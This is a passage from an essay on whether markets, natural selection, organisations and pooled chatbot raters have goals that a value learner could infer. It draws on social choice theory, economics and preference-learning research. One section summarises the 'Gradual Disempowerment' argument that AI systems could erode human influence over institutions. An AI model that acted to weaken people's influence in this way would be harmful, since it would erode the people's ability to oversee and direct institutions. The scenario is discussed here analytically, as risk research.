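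His critics reply that he uses the wrong measure. Selection within a population favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the total grows. One critic imagines a gene that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more, but each copy also makes every member of the species, carrier or not, reproduce slightly less. The gene spreads to the whole species, even if the species dies out as a result. The defectors in the prisoner's dilemma also spread while mean fitness falls from 2.89 to 1. By the critics' measure, people do badly, because many could have more children and knowingly choose not to.

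A different commenter objects that measuring a gene's success by its relative frequency gives absurd results. A gene that cut a population from a million to ten and was present in all ten survivors would have a perfect score. Cannell argues that selection also acts between groups and species, which works against such genes. Another participant proposes measuring success by a species' total body mass.

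| Goal assigned to selection | Main evidence | Verdict on humans |
|---|---|---|
| More copies of human genes | Size of the human population | Great success |
| A larger share for one's own genes | Children people could have and choose not to | Failure |
| More total body mass | Combined weight of each species | Success, though cattle do better |

The two sides agree about nearly all the facts in this table, including how many people there are and that many use contraception. They reach opposite conclusions because they start from different goals, and they could not determine which goal to use by counting more people or genes.

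The critics have the better account of how selection works. They grant that species also compete, but hold that most selection takes place among rival genes within a population. The prisoner's dilemma shows that such competition can reduce the total number of copies. One critic also complains, as Dennett did about the lectern, that Cannell looks at an extreme outcome and then declares that the search was for that outcome all along.

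However, relative frequency is a poor goal for selection too. Saying that selection favours the genes that become relatively more common is close to defining selection, and it does not predict which genes those will be. It also does not identify a single outcome as the goal, because one version of a gene can become relatively more common only if another becomes less so. A value learner that tried to serve this goal would first have to decide which version to help.

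## Whether a market has preferences

A market seems more likely than natural selection to have a goal, because its traders have goals and economists have proved that, under certain conditions, the outcome of their trading maximises something. If knowing what is maximised helped to predict prices and purchases, step 1 of the argument would hold for markets.

### The sum that a market maximises

Introductory textbooks describe a market in which everyone is well informed and takes prices as given, and no trade affects bystanders. Prices adjust until people want to buy as much of each good as others want to sell. Economists call this a competitive equilibrium, and it is efficient in the sense that no rearrangement could benefit one person without harming another.

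In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi proved that such an outcome also maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities:

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Here U₁ is the first person's utility, which measures how well off she is, and w₁ is its weight in the sum. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, explains that each weight is inversely proportional to the person's marginal utility of consumption, the benefit she would get from one more pound to spend. Rich people usually benefit less from an extra pound, so they get higher weights.

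Suppose an extra pound gives a rich person 1 unit of utility and a poor person 100. If the weights were equal, moving a pound from the rich person to the poor one would raise the weighted sum by 99. But trade will not move that pound, because the rich person would get nothing in return. The market outcome can therefore maximise the sum only if the rich person's weight is 100 times the poor person's, so that moving the pound leaves the sum unchanged.

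*Yquilibrium* (2023) finds the same weights by solving for prices instead of for who gets what. *The Economy's Potential* (2022) gives a small example in which two people have a total income of 3, and a person with weight α has an income of 3α.

A common assumption is that utility is the natural logarithm of wealth. An extra pound is then worth 1 divided by the person's wealth, so each person's weight is her wealth. Suppose two people with this utility function need the same medicine, and there is only one dose. Each will pay at most the sum whose loss would cancel the benefit of the medicine.

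| | Richer buyer | Poorer buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Most the buyer will pay | 500 | 50 |
| Utility of that payment | ln(100,000/99,500) ≈ 0.005 | ln(1,000/950) ≈ 0.051 |
| Weight | 100 | 1 |
| Utility × weight | about 0.50 | about 0.05 |

The richer buyer offers ten times as much and gets the medicine, although the poorer buyer would benefit about ten times as much from it. Ranking the buyers by their offers therefore reverses their ranking by benefit.

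Now suppose that the poorer buyer inherits 10,000. She still values the medicine at about 5 per cent of her wealth, so she will pay 550 and outbid the other buyer. Neither illness has changed, but an observer who had attributed to the market a preference for treating the richer patient would have to conclude that this preference had changed.

The comparison assumes that both people have the same utility function and that it makes sense to compare their utilities. Some economists doubt the second assumption. If they are right, nobody can say whether the dose went to the right person.

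Negishi's theorem, unlike Dennett's believing lectern, has a practical use. To find an equilibrium, an economist can try some weights, work out the best allocation under them, check whether each person could afford their part of it, and adjust the weights until everyone can. This requires only one number per person, however many goods there are. But the predictions come from people's utilities and from what they own, which the weighted sum only combines. When a tax or an invention changes people's incomes, the economist has to calculate new weights, so treating the weighted sum as the market's goal does little to help predict how the market will respond.

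### Climate models that use the market's weights

Several well-known climate policy models are used to find the policy that maximises a sum of people's utilities with Negishi's weights. One is RICE, which the economist William Nordhaus helped develop. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on the subject describes the rule as multiplying a policy's effect on each person's utility by that person's wealth, then adding the results.

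Nordhaus wrote in 2013 that economists can interpret such a calculation as a simulation of how competitive markets behave or as a way to compare policies by their effects on welfare. The first interpretation attributes a goal to the market, and the second uses that goal to judge policies. Lang notes that people sometimes confuse the two and appear to treat a simulated market outcome as advice about what governments should do.

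To find out how much the weights matter, Lang ran RICE with equal weights for everyone. With a single worldwide carbon price, the best price for 2025 was about 15 per cent higher than under the market's weights. When prices could differ between regions, total emissions were 21 per cent lower. The higher worldwide price is mainly due to Africa, which has the most to lose from additional warming and the fastest-growing population. The best carbon price for Africa is more than twice the best price for the United States. Africa's losses count for less under the market's weights because Africans are poorer.

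Lang proves that equal weights can favour a stricter or a looser policy, depending on who suffers from warming and who pays to prevent it.

Modellers chose Negishi's weights because, with equal weights and no other restriction, a model would recommend moving large sums from rich regions to poor ones, which they considered politically unrealistic. But Lang prohibits such transfers in the model, so it isn't necessary to give poor people less weight. The economist Elizabeth Stanton also noticed that these models inconsistently assume that an extra dollar matters less to richer people in the future, but not that it matters less to richer people in another region today.

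### Why a crowd need not choose like one shopper

Another way to give a market preferences is to look only at total purchases. Economists often assume a representative consumer, an imagined single buyer whose choices would match the total demand of many real buyers, but this assumption can fail even with two buyers. The model of the stock market as a single investor relies on a similar assumption.

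Suppose Ruth and Omar each have 12 to spend. Ruth always buys 6 litres of milk first and spends what is left on bread. Omar always buys 6 loaves first and spends what is left on milk. On Monday a loaf costs 1 and a litre of milk costs 2. On Tuesday the prices are swapped.

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0 loaves, 6 litres | 3 loaves, 6 litres |
| Omar | 6 loaves, 3 litres | 6 loaves, 0 litres |
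| Total | 6 loaves, 9 litres | 9 loaves, 6 litres |

Ruth and Omar each choose consistently, but their combined purchases fail the economists' test for a single consistent shopper. Each day the pair spent 24 on their basket when the other day's basket would have cost only 21. A value learner that modelled the pair as one person would have to treat at least one day's shopping as a mistake, although neither Ruth nor Omar made one.

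Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains a much more general result, which Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu established in the 1970s. It concerns excess demand, which is how much of each good people want at given prices beyond what they already own. When the excess demands of many sensible individuals are added together, only three properties are certain to survive:

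- A small change in prices causes only a small change in demand.
- The total value of what people want to buy equals the total value of what they want to sell.
- Doubling every price makes no difference.

For any pattern of total excess demand with these three properties, some population of perfectly consistent people would produce it, at least as long as no price gets too close to zero. Some of these patterns have several equilibria, so the prices at which such a market settles may depend on where they started.

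Kirman and a colleague proved in 1986 that the result still holds if everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income, so the trouble does not come from assuming very different people.

These proofs show what could happen, but real markets may be better behaved. Jerison (1997), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, notes that data on total demand over time rarely fail the test of consistent choice, although the data are limited. There is also a theoretical reason to expect some regularity, which is that people's quirks can cancel out if people differ enough. Kirman reports Jean-Michel Grandmont's finding that when preferences are sufficiently spread out, total demand is well behaved even if individuals do not maximise anything, provided they keep within their budgets.

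Grandmont's result is useful to economists who want to forecast demand, but it also means that a crowd can pass the test even when nobody in it chooses consistently.

### When the representative disagrees with everyone

Even if total demand matches the choices of a single imagined "representative consumer" at every price and income, a value learner that finds out what this consumer prefers and provides it can harm every real consumer. Jerison showed in 1984 that the representative can prefer situation A to situation B when all the people it represents prefer B to A.

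His 1997 paper gives an example in which the discrepancy is large. Two people with equal incomes buy two goods, and the price of one good doubles. Each person would need 75 per cent more income to be as well off as before, but the representative consumer would need only 12 per cent more. Since 1.75 divided by 1.12 is about 1.56, the real consumers need an income about 56 per cent higher than the representative does. A learner that used the representative's preferences would judge it an improvement to let the price double and give both people 40 per cent more income, even though both would be worse off.

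The difference arises because the representative's preferences must be inferred from average purchases. As the price rises in small steps, the extra income needed to compensate for each step depends on how much of the good people are buying. In Jerison's example, people who become even slightly worse off buy much less of it. One of the two people needs slightly more than the average compensation, does not get it, and cuts back sharply. Average purchases fall, which makes the good seem less important, so the next payment is smaller still. Soon both people are short of money, and the representative seems hardly to mind the price.

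This pair of consumers is unusual, and Jerison thinks that dropping representative consumers from economics would go too far. In his 1984 example, a payment of less than 0.5 per cent of total income was enough to remove the disagreement. If the representative divides its spending between two goods in fixed proportions, as economists often assume, the gap after a price doubles can't be more than about 6 per cent. The gap was about 2 per cent in one example based on models of economic growth and about 3 per cent in another.

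A representative consumer may therefore be good enough for estimating the effect of a sales tax, but a value learner could not tell from total demand alone whether it had one of the harmless cases. Jerison (2023), in *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer*, adds that a representative consumer can exist even when the income distribution is not optimal by any standard that takes everyone's welfare into account. Its existence therefore does not indicate that anyone has already balanced people's interests.

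Representative consumers are also rare. In the 1950s the economist Terence Gorman showed that total demand is unaffected by how income is distributed only if everyone would spend an extra pound in the same way. A student and a retired banker plainly would not. Jerison finds that a typical economy with more than two goods has no representative consumer, even if each person's income follows a fixed rule.

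Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, set a slightly different requirement, that the representative's utility function be of the same type as everyone else's. Suppose everyone has logarithmic utility, and half the population has 100,000 each while the other half has 1,000 each. Their average wealth is 50,500, but their average utility is that of someone with 10,000, so a representative with the average wealth would seem much better off than the people are on average.

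Jackson and Yariv prove that, where people consume separately, such a representative exists only if utility is linear in what each person receives. An extra pound would then be worth as much to a millionaire as to a poor person, and the market's weights would be equal, so the medicine would go to the person who benefited most. Economists rarely assume linear utility because it is implausible. The theorem does not rule out a representative with another type of utility function, but Jerison's results give little reason to trust one.

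### Hayek's market without a purpose

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a reason to expect that a market's preferences would be hard to find. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that the economic problem is to make good use of resources known to members of society, for "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". No single mind has all this information, and it would be a mistake to analyse society as if one did.

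In a 1968 essay made available by the IEA (2016), a British think tank, Hayek blamed the word "economy" for some of the confusion. A household or a firm is an economy in the original sense, because it arranges its resources to serve a single ranking of ends. A national "economy" is a network of many such economies, each with its own ends. He proposed calling the network a "catallaxy", from a Greek verb that means both to exchange and to turn from an enemy into a friend. A baker and a customer who disagree about religion can still trade bread for money without either adopting the other's purposes.

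Step 1 fails for markets because we can explain what happens in a market without giving the market an aim of its own. The baker wants to pay the rent and the customer wants lunch. These aims, together with what each person owns and the rules for trading, are enough to explain the trades they make.

Hayek also drew a political conclusion, that it is a mistake to judge a market by a sum of its particular results. He accepted that people's shares depend partly on luck, and supported a minimum income from outside the market, but opposed adjusting market incomes to fit an ideal of distributive justice. His conclusion does not follow from the market's lack of purpose. People build flood defences even though a river has no purpose, and they can likewise object that the medicine went to the patient who needed it less without supposing that the market intended it. Hayek's stronger argument is a claim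 about consequences, which economists can test, that interfering with incomes weakens people's incentive to use what they know and so reduces the total available to share.

### Whether traders could give a market preferences

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth defended a view between Hayek's and the representative-consumer model. He started from the fact that a good financial market is very hard to exploit. An agent with circular preferences would pay to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, and end up with what it started with, but less money. Markets don't do this. Wentworth argued that a market is a counterexample to the inference, common among theorists, that anything which avoids such losses must be maximising some utility function.

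Suppose Alice and Bob are the only traders, and together they own 30,000 peppers and 30,000 mushrooms. This simplifies an example in Nate Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Alice cares twice as much about a given percentage change in her peppers as in her mushrooms, and Bob has the opposite taste. An outsider offers 15,000 peppers for 15,000 mushrooms. The market accepts if Alice owns nearly everything and refuses if Bob does. The totals are the same in both cases, so no ranking of totals can explain both decisions, which depend on who owns what.

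Wentworth concluded that a market resembles a committee in which every member has a veto. If one member wants pepperoni on the pizza and another wants mushrooms, the committee keeps whichever topping it already has. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning that it does not rank some pairs of options at all. If it liked the two toppings equally, it would accept a small bribe to switch, but it would refuse one. Similarly, a market does not rank two distributions of wealth, because the traders will not agree to give their money away.

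Soares replied that a market of sufficiently capable traders would not leave its preferences incomplete. Suppose that one offer would take 1 pepper from Alice and give Bob 2 mushrooms, and another would give Alice 3 peppers and take 2 mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they instead accepted both, Alice would gain 2 peppers and Bob would have as many mushrooms as before. Alice could then give Bob a pepper, and each would be a pepper better off.

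This persuaded Wentworth, who developed the reply with a co-author in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). In their example, two friends share a pizza and can change its topping only if both agree. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one likes anchovy best and the other likes it least. Their vetoes can leave them with mushroom. They would do better to sign a contract in which each gives up a veto with some probability. With the right probabilities, they get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that a group will keep finding such bargains until its preferences are complete and it acts like a single utility maximiser. It ends by asking economists who think that markets have no representative agent "why aren't you rich yet?", since anybody who arranged the missing contracts could charge for doing so.

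One answer is that the contracts may cost more than they are worth. Traders have to find one another, agree how to divide the gain and trust that everyone will comply, and each has a reason to conceal how much a deal is worth to them. *Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges that bargaining can break down and that the argument needs changes if traders expect different offers in future. In the dialogue, Soares readily agrees that many existing systems pass up certain gains. So the reply describes ideal traders better than it describes the London Stock Exchange today.

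If everyone in a market did sign such a contract, the market would act on complete preferences, and attributing a goal to it would be much more reasonable. But that goal would be a bargain among the signatories, in which rich traders would have more to offer than poor ones and people with nothing to trade would have no part. A value learner would still have no good reason to adopt the market's goal in place of the interests of the people affected.

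### What prices do tell a value learner

Prices are useful to a system that helps someone shop, because they show what she would have to give up to get something. They also convey information that she could not easily collect. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce, and its users see the price rise and use less without needing to know whether somebody has found a new use for tin or a source of supply has disappeared.

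The cause of a price rise matters, however, when learning what people want. The price of tin can rise by the same amount whether someone finds a new use for it or a mine floods, but only the new use means that somebody wants tin more than before. A price also reflects the value of a little more of something, rather than the value of having any at all. Water is cheap in a rainy country because people have plenty, so a learner that ranked goods by price would put it far below perfume.

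Individual purchases are more informative than market prices, especially if the learner also knows what each buyer can afford. The two patients offered 500 and 50 for the medicine, or 0.5 per cent of the first patient's wealth and 5 per cent of the second's. If utility is logarithmic, these percentages nearly equal the patients' benefits of 0.005 and 0.051, so dividing each payment by the buyer's wealth removes the market's weights. Somebody still has to decide that logarithmic utility is a fair basis for comparing the two patients, because no record of their spending can establish that.

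Even this correction works only for people who can pay something. A third patient, with no money, would make no offer, so a learner that relied on payments would have no evidence that she needed the medicine.

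## When an organisation or a pool of raters counts as one agent

A company, unlike a market, has a board that sets aims, accounts that record progress towards them and managers who change the plan when results fall short. If anything other than a person or an animal can rightly be said to have a goal, an organisation like this probably can. The people whom developers pay to compare chatbot answers are a very different group, but the usual software for training chatbots on their judgements treats them all as a single chooser.

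### What makes a group an agent

The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for an intentional agent. It has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its desires. It can also act on its surroundings to satisfy its desires, guided by its beliefs. The fast-food chain whose tills prompt cashiers to offer larger drinks seems to meet all three. Its sales reports show how many large drinks it sold, its annual plan sets a target, and head office changes the prompts when sales fall short.

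List argues that such agency is real and not just a figure of speech, because social scientists cannot make sense of what firms and states do without treating them as agents. If an explanation needs a property, we have a provisional reason to believe the property exists, and physicists have a similar reason to believe in electromagnetic fields. List adds that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' model of a self-interested agent better than any human does.

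This is a stricter version of step 2, because the goal must be necessary to explain the behaviour, not just predict it well. It excludes pedestrians who happen to be on the same street, and also workers on strike, who act together but remain separate agents. *Group Agency*, the 2011 book by List and the philosopher Philip Pettit, also excludes markets and electorates, because the dispositions of individual investors and voters are enough to explain what markets and electorates do.

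### Three judges and two premises

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, describe a problem for the view that we can explain what a company or a court does just as well by looking at its members as by treating it as one agent. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

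| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the majority's three answers contradict one another. The defendant is liable if the court votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, but not if it votes only on the conclusion. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

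In another of their examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each employee doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each condition, so a company that takes the majority view on each one and reasons from those views will make a sacrifice that none of its members supports.

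Voting on issues one at a time can also cause trouble. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier decisions may commit it to an answer that most members reject.

List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure can avoid the dilemma while meeting four conditions:

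- It works for every combination of consistent individual views.
- It always produces a complete and consistent set of group views.
- It gives every member equal influence.
- It settles each question only by members' views on that question, using the same rule for all questions.

Majority voting fails the second condition. List and Pettit think that a group which wants to act consistently should usually give up the fourth and let its answers to some questions determine its answers to others. Its view on a question may then differ from the view of most or all of its members. Two courts whose judges held identical opinions could also reach opposite verdicts if they used different procedures. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes do not reduce to those of its members, and that such a group has a mind of its own in a fairly literal sense.

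The group's attitudes still depend entirely on the members' attitudes and the procedure. Anyone who knew both could work out the court's verdict without mentioning what the court believes. The dilemma rules out a simpler reduction, in which the court believes something whenever most of its judges do.

### Members who vote to get their way

The main objection to List and Pettit's argument is that it assumes honest voting. Suppose the court votes on the premises, and Judge 1 cares more about the verdict than about the reasons for it. She thinks there was a valid contract but no breach, so she wants the defendant to go free. If she votes honestly, he will be liable. If she instead joins Judge 2 in voting that there was no valid contract, that premise fails and he goes free. The court would have reached the same verdict by voting on the conclusion, so the procedure has made no difference, and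 the verdict follows from what the judges want.

Such votes can also give a group beliefs that none of its members holds. Suppose a party of three will support cutting emissions only if it accepts two premises, that emissions warm the planet and that cuts would not do too much harm. All three members know that emissions warm the planet, but two of them oppose the cuts and vote against both premises to make sure the party does too. An observer who treated the party as an agent would conclude that it doubts climate science, and might then wrongly predict that the members won't buy flood insurance for its headquarters.

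This objection is serious for small committees whose members can guess how the others will vote. It is weaker for a large company, where most decisions are not made by vote and few employees could change the company's aims by misreporting their opinions.

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests the idea on the US Supreme Court. In the 1949 case *Tidewater*, five of the nine justices agreed that residents of Washington, DC could sue people from the states in federal court. Three relied on Congress's power to govern the capital, and the other two held that the capital counts as a state. A majority of the Court rejected each reason. If later judges saw the Court as an agent with reasons of its own, they should give the reason in its leading opinion as much authority as the ruling.

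The study found 16 cases of this kind, but two were so recent that its database did not include the later cases citing them. For the other 14, it used GPT-5 to classify later citations as positive, negative or neutral. Later judges treated the ruling more favourably than the leading reason in nine cases, less favourably in three and equally in two. The typical difference was small but statistically significant (p = 0.04). The study concludes that lawyers trace the Court's decisions to its individual members.

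That seems right for the Supreme Court, but the study uses the Court because the justices publish their individual votes and reasons. Outsiders have less need to attribute a mind to a group when they can look up what each member thinks. They rarely know as much about a company's directors, so judges' treatment of the Court is weak evidence of how best to explain a company.

In *Why people are atypical agents* (2002), Don Ross argues that philosophers should not treat competent adults as the standard example of an agent. In his view, simple systems that pursue goals and respond to feedback, such as insects, fit the concept more consistently, and people are agents only by extension, as countries and corporations are. A person with conflicting aims may resemble a committee in some ways. Bennett's unity condition counts against Ross's view of insects, since it denies goals to creatures whose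 behaviour a simple reflex can explain, and many insects would fail it. But if Ross is right, a value learner that searched for the clearest agents would pick ants over its users. How clearly something counts as an agent therefore doesn't settle how much weight its goals deserve, and this applies to companies as well as ants.

### Whether an institution's purpose is what it does

Even if a hospital or a transport authority is an agent, a value learner still has to work out what it is trying to do, and official statements of purpose can be misleading. The British management consultant Stafford Beer proposed ignoring them. In *What is cybernetics?*, an address to the University of Valladolid, Beer (2002) defended the dictum that "the purpose of a system is what it does". He had introduced it in 1979, adding that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it constantly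 fails to do.

Beer had to wait a long time for his garage to get parts for his car. He supposed that the manufacturer had designed its supply system to keep little money tied up in stock, but to him it was a system for not supplying parts. He acknowledged that such examples were somewhat absurd, but argued from them that observers attribute purposes to systems. A learner that observed the manufacturer's customers could therefore attribute a different purpose to it than one that observed its accounts.

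The blogger Scott Alexander objects that the dictum confuses aims with results. A cancer hospital may cure two-thirds of its patients, but its purpose is to cure as many as it can. In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, his reply to the dictum's defenders, Alexander points out that even a goal an institution never achieves can help predict its behaviour. Iran's intelligence service has repeatedly failed to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme, but someone who knows it is trying to keep them out can still predict that it will question security staff and intercept messages.

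Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) handles failure better than Beer's dictum does, because it compares what an agent did with what else it could have done. If the hospital regularly chooses the treatments most likely to work, a program with a good model of medicine can infer that the hospital wants to cure everyone. Side effects are harder to distinguish from goals. New York's buses carry passengers and emit carbon dioxide, and as long as the two rise and fall together, the buses' record fits either aim. Seeing choices that separate the two would help, as it did with sweetness and energy. The city would probably buy buses that emitted nothing if they were the same price, but it would not buy buses that emitted just as much and carried nobody.

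The dictum has better support than Beer's example of the car. Aashish Reddy, in the reply *Come On Scott Alexander…*, considers it a useful rule of thumb. In a comment that Alexander reprints, Reddy gives the example of a civil service that claims to deliver rapid change but rewards its staff for caution. Alexander replies that we can simply say the service aims for change but its incentives prevent it. For a value learner, the incentives matter more than how we describe the service's purpose. If it took slowness to be the goal, it might help officials delay, and if it read only the mission statement, it might write ambitious plans that officials would be afraid to approve.

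Sometimes no single institution causes an outcome. A commenter argued that his government raises house prices on purpose, to benefit owners. Alexander answers that in the United States the causes include residents who want quiet suburbs, environmentalists who want to protect open land, campaigners against gentrification, and foreign investors who want somewhere to keep their savings. Many of these people want something other than high prices. A learner that attributed the goal of high prices to "the housing system" would be inferring an agent that doesn't exist.

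### The priorities hidden in a tax schedule

Economists have their own method for inferring what governments want. In the theory of optimal taxation, one starts with how much the government values an extra pound for people at each income, works out how much less people will earn if it taxes them more, and calculates the best tax rates. The inverse method starts with the actual rates and calculates the values that would make them the best ones. For the top rate, a common version of the theory gives

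g = 1 − a × e × t/(1 − t)

Here *t* is the tax rate on the highest incomes, and *g* is the value the government puts on an extra pound for top earners, relative to a pound of public revenue. *e* measures how strongly top earners respond to tax, and *a* describes how quickly incomes thin out towards the top. Suppose the top rate is 50 per cent and *a* is 2. If *e* is 0.25, then *g* is 0.5, so the government values an extra pound for a top earner half as much as a pound of revenue. If *e* is 0.5, *g* is zero. If *e* is 0.6, *g* is −0.2, which means the government would give up revenue to make the rich poorer.

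The tax rate is the same in all three cases, and only the economist's estimate of how people respond has changed. Bourguignon and Spadaro (2012) applied the method to France in *Tax-benefit Revealed Social Preferences* and found that, under some plausible assumptions about how people respond to tax, the French system implied negative weights for the richest people. Officials are more likely to have misjudged the response, or never calculated it, than to have wanted to pay to make those people worse off.

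*Revealed Social Preferences of Dutch Political Parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017) applied the method to the detailed tax plans that Dutch parties publish before elections. Every party's plan implied more weight for people on middle incomes than for the poor. Left-wing parties would be unlikely to defend that ranking in public, but their plans implied it too. The parties' weights were also very close to those implied by the existing tax system. Jacobs and colleagues attribute the pattern largely to politics. Many voters have middle incomes, and a party that wants to change the system still has to start from it.

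A government could therefore meet List's three conditions and still not have the goal that the calculation attributes to it. The weights describe rates that grew out of elections, compromises and old legislation. A learner that used the weights to design a new housing benefit would build those compromises into a policy that nobody had yet discussed.

An AI system that works for an organisation can often avoid this problem by asking the people authorised to speak for it. Korinek and Balwit call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it also takes into account everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a social network's recommendation system keeps users engaged, as the company wanted, but increases political polarisation. Correctly identifying an organisation's goal is therefore enough for direct alignment but not for social alignment.

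### Institutions that need people less

A value learner might reasonably assume that a state or company serves people tolerably well, and so treat its actions as indirect evidence of what they want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect this evidence to become less reliable. It argues that institutions have served people partly because they needed people's cooperation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People in these roles can withhold their cooperation, which gives them influence even where they have no vote.

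If AI systems do more of this work, institutions will depend on people less. A state that can collect most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy and educated. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the effects to reinforce one another. For instance, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence law, and the new laws could make it easier to replace workers. This could happen without any AI system seizing power or anyone intending it.

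The paper offers an argument, not a measurement, and people could resist. For example, voters could tax automated companies and share the proceeds while they still had enough influence to pass the law. By this argument, though, a value learner could make matters worse. Suppose it learned public priorities from government budgets, and a government that no longer relied on educated workers cut school spending. The learner would infer that people cared less about education than before, and might advise other governments to make the same cut.

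### Three raters fitted as one

The people who rate a chatbot's answers are a much looser group than a company or a government. They typically work alone, do not discuss their judgements and have no procedure for settling disagreements. By List's conditions, they are closer to the pedestrians than to the court. Developers nevertheless usually fit one reward function to all the raters' comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) observes that the inventors of these methods had "a single, perhaps representative, user in mind", an assumption much like the economists' representative consumer.

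The software uses the same formula for a choice between two answers as for tea and coffee, with β set to 1. Suppose three raters each compare every pair of the answers A, B and C once. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B.

| Comparison | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A wins 2–1 |
| B or C | B | B | C | B wins 2–1 |
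| C or A | A | C | C | C wins 2–1 |

The majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. As in the contract case, the majority is inconsistent even though each person is consistent. The court has a procedure for reaching a verdict despite this, but the software gives all three answers the same score. It fits the scores so that each answer's expected number of wins equals its actual number, and every answer wins three of its six comparisons. The model therefore gives each answer an even chance of winning any comparison.

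Every rater has a first choice and a last choice, but an engineer who looked at the scores would conclude that the raters don't mind which answer the chatbot gives. Collecting nine million comparisons in the same proportions would give equal scores again. *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone's Individual Preferences* makes the general point that pooled data from people who all fit one theory of choice can appear to fit a competing theory, and that larger samples and replications cannot detect or repair the error.

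### What a pooled score measures

A perfect cycle like this may be rare, but raters often differ in ways that the record omits. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, calls these differences hidden context and shows that the standard method ranks answers by Borda count if raters see every pair equally often. In this voting system, each rater gives an answer one point for every rival it beats, and the answer with the most points wins.

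A well-known weakness of the Borda count is that adding an answer can reverse the order of two others. Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. If A and B were the only answers, A would win by 3 points to 2. With C included, B wins by 7 points to 6, even though no rater prefers C to B. The preference attributed to the pool therefore depends partly on which answers the developers chose to show the raters.

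Siththaranjan and colleagues also imagined a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of the students who rate it are well off and prefer answers that leave out federal grants for poorer families. Poorer students need that information to find out whether they can afford to go at all. Suppose that four-fifths of the raters are well off, and the two kinds of answer have the following value to each group:

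| | Well-off students (80%) | Poorer students (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General advice | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Advice on grants | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |

On average, advice on grants is much better than general advice. But under the choice formula, well-off students pick general advice about 73 per cent of the time, and poorer students almost never do. Overall, general advice is chosen in 58.5 per cent of comparisons. Its score in the pooled model is therefore higher by ln(0.585/0.415), or about 0.34, and a chatbot trained to maximise that score would leave out the grants.

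### How far training can fall short

*Distortion of AI Alignment* measures this kind of loss by dividing the best average value a chatbot could have achieved by the average value it does achieve. For the college chatbot, the distortion is 2.0 divided by 0.8, or 2.5. The paper's worst-case analysis puts values on a scale from 0 to 1. With standard training, the worst-case distortion is at least roughly β, the number that expresses how closely choices follow value. If developers also require the trained chatbot to stay close to its original behaviour, as they usually do, the worst case can grow exponentially with β, or even without limit, depending on which pairs of answers the raters see.

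These results concern worst cases, so they do not show how badly any existing chatbot serves its users. They are more favourable than older results about voting, which assumed that people always choose what they prefer. Occasional lapses help show how strong a preference is, because people who barely prefer one answer will sometimes pick the other, while people with a lot at stake hardly ever will. If every student had always chosen the answer they preferred, the record would have shown only an 80–20 split, however much the grants mattered.

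One proposed fix, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a way of answering, possibly a random mixture, that raters would prefer to any alternative at least half the time. It does not need a single scale of scores. For the three raters in the cycle, it would give each answer a third of the time. Its worst-case distortion is about β/2, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* proves that no method can guarantee much better from such comparisons alone. It would not help the poorer students, though, because with only two kinds of answer it would also choose general advice, which wins 58 per cent of comparisons.

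A larger sample would not help them either. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, treats a chatbot's training data as a sample of people's opinions on a sample of questions. For yes-or-no questions, Qiu proves that following the majority in a large enough sample comes close to maximising the population's utility, and that the sample must be larger if the chatbot can behave in more varied ways. But "utility" here means the share of opinions the decision matches, so general advice would get 0.8 and advice on grants 0.2. When questions have three or more possible answers, Qiu proves that no method can meet three reasonable requirements at once, which are roughly to respect unanimous preferences, to ignore irrelevant alternatives and to settle on an answer as the sample grows. The difficulty comes from cycles like that of the three raters.

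### Repairs that keep people apart

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Developers can take a wide range as a sign that something missing from the record, such as a student's income, may be affecting the judgements. The chatbot can then avoid answers that some people might find very bad. This sign does not always appear. If the ranges are bell curves, the three raters' answers will all have the same average score, and developers cannot tell from the comparisons how wide the curves should be.

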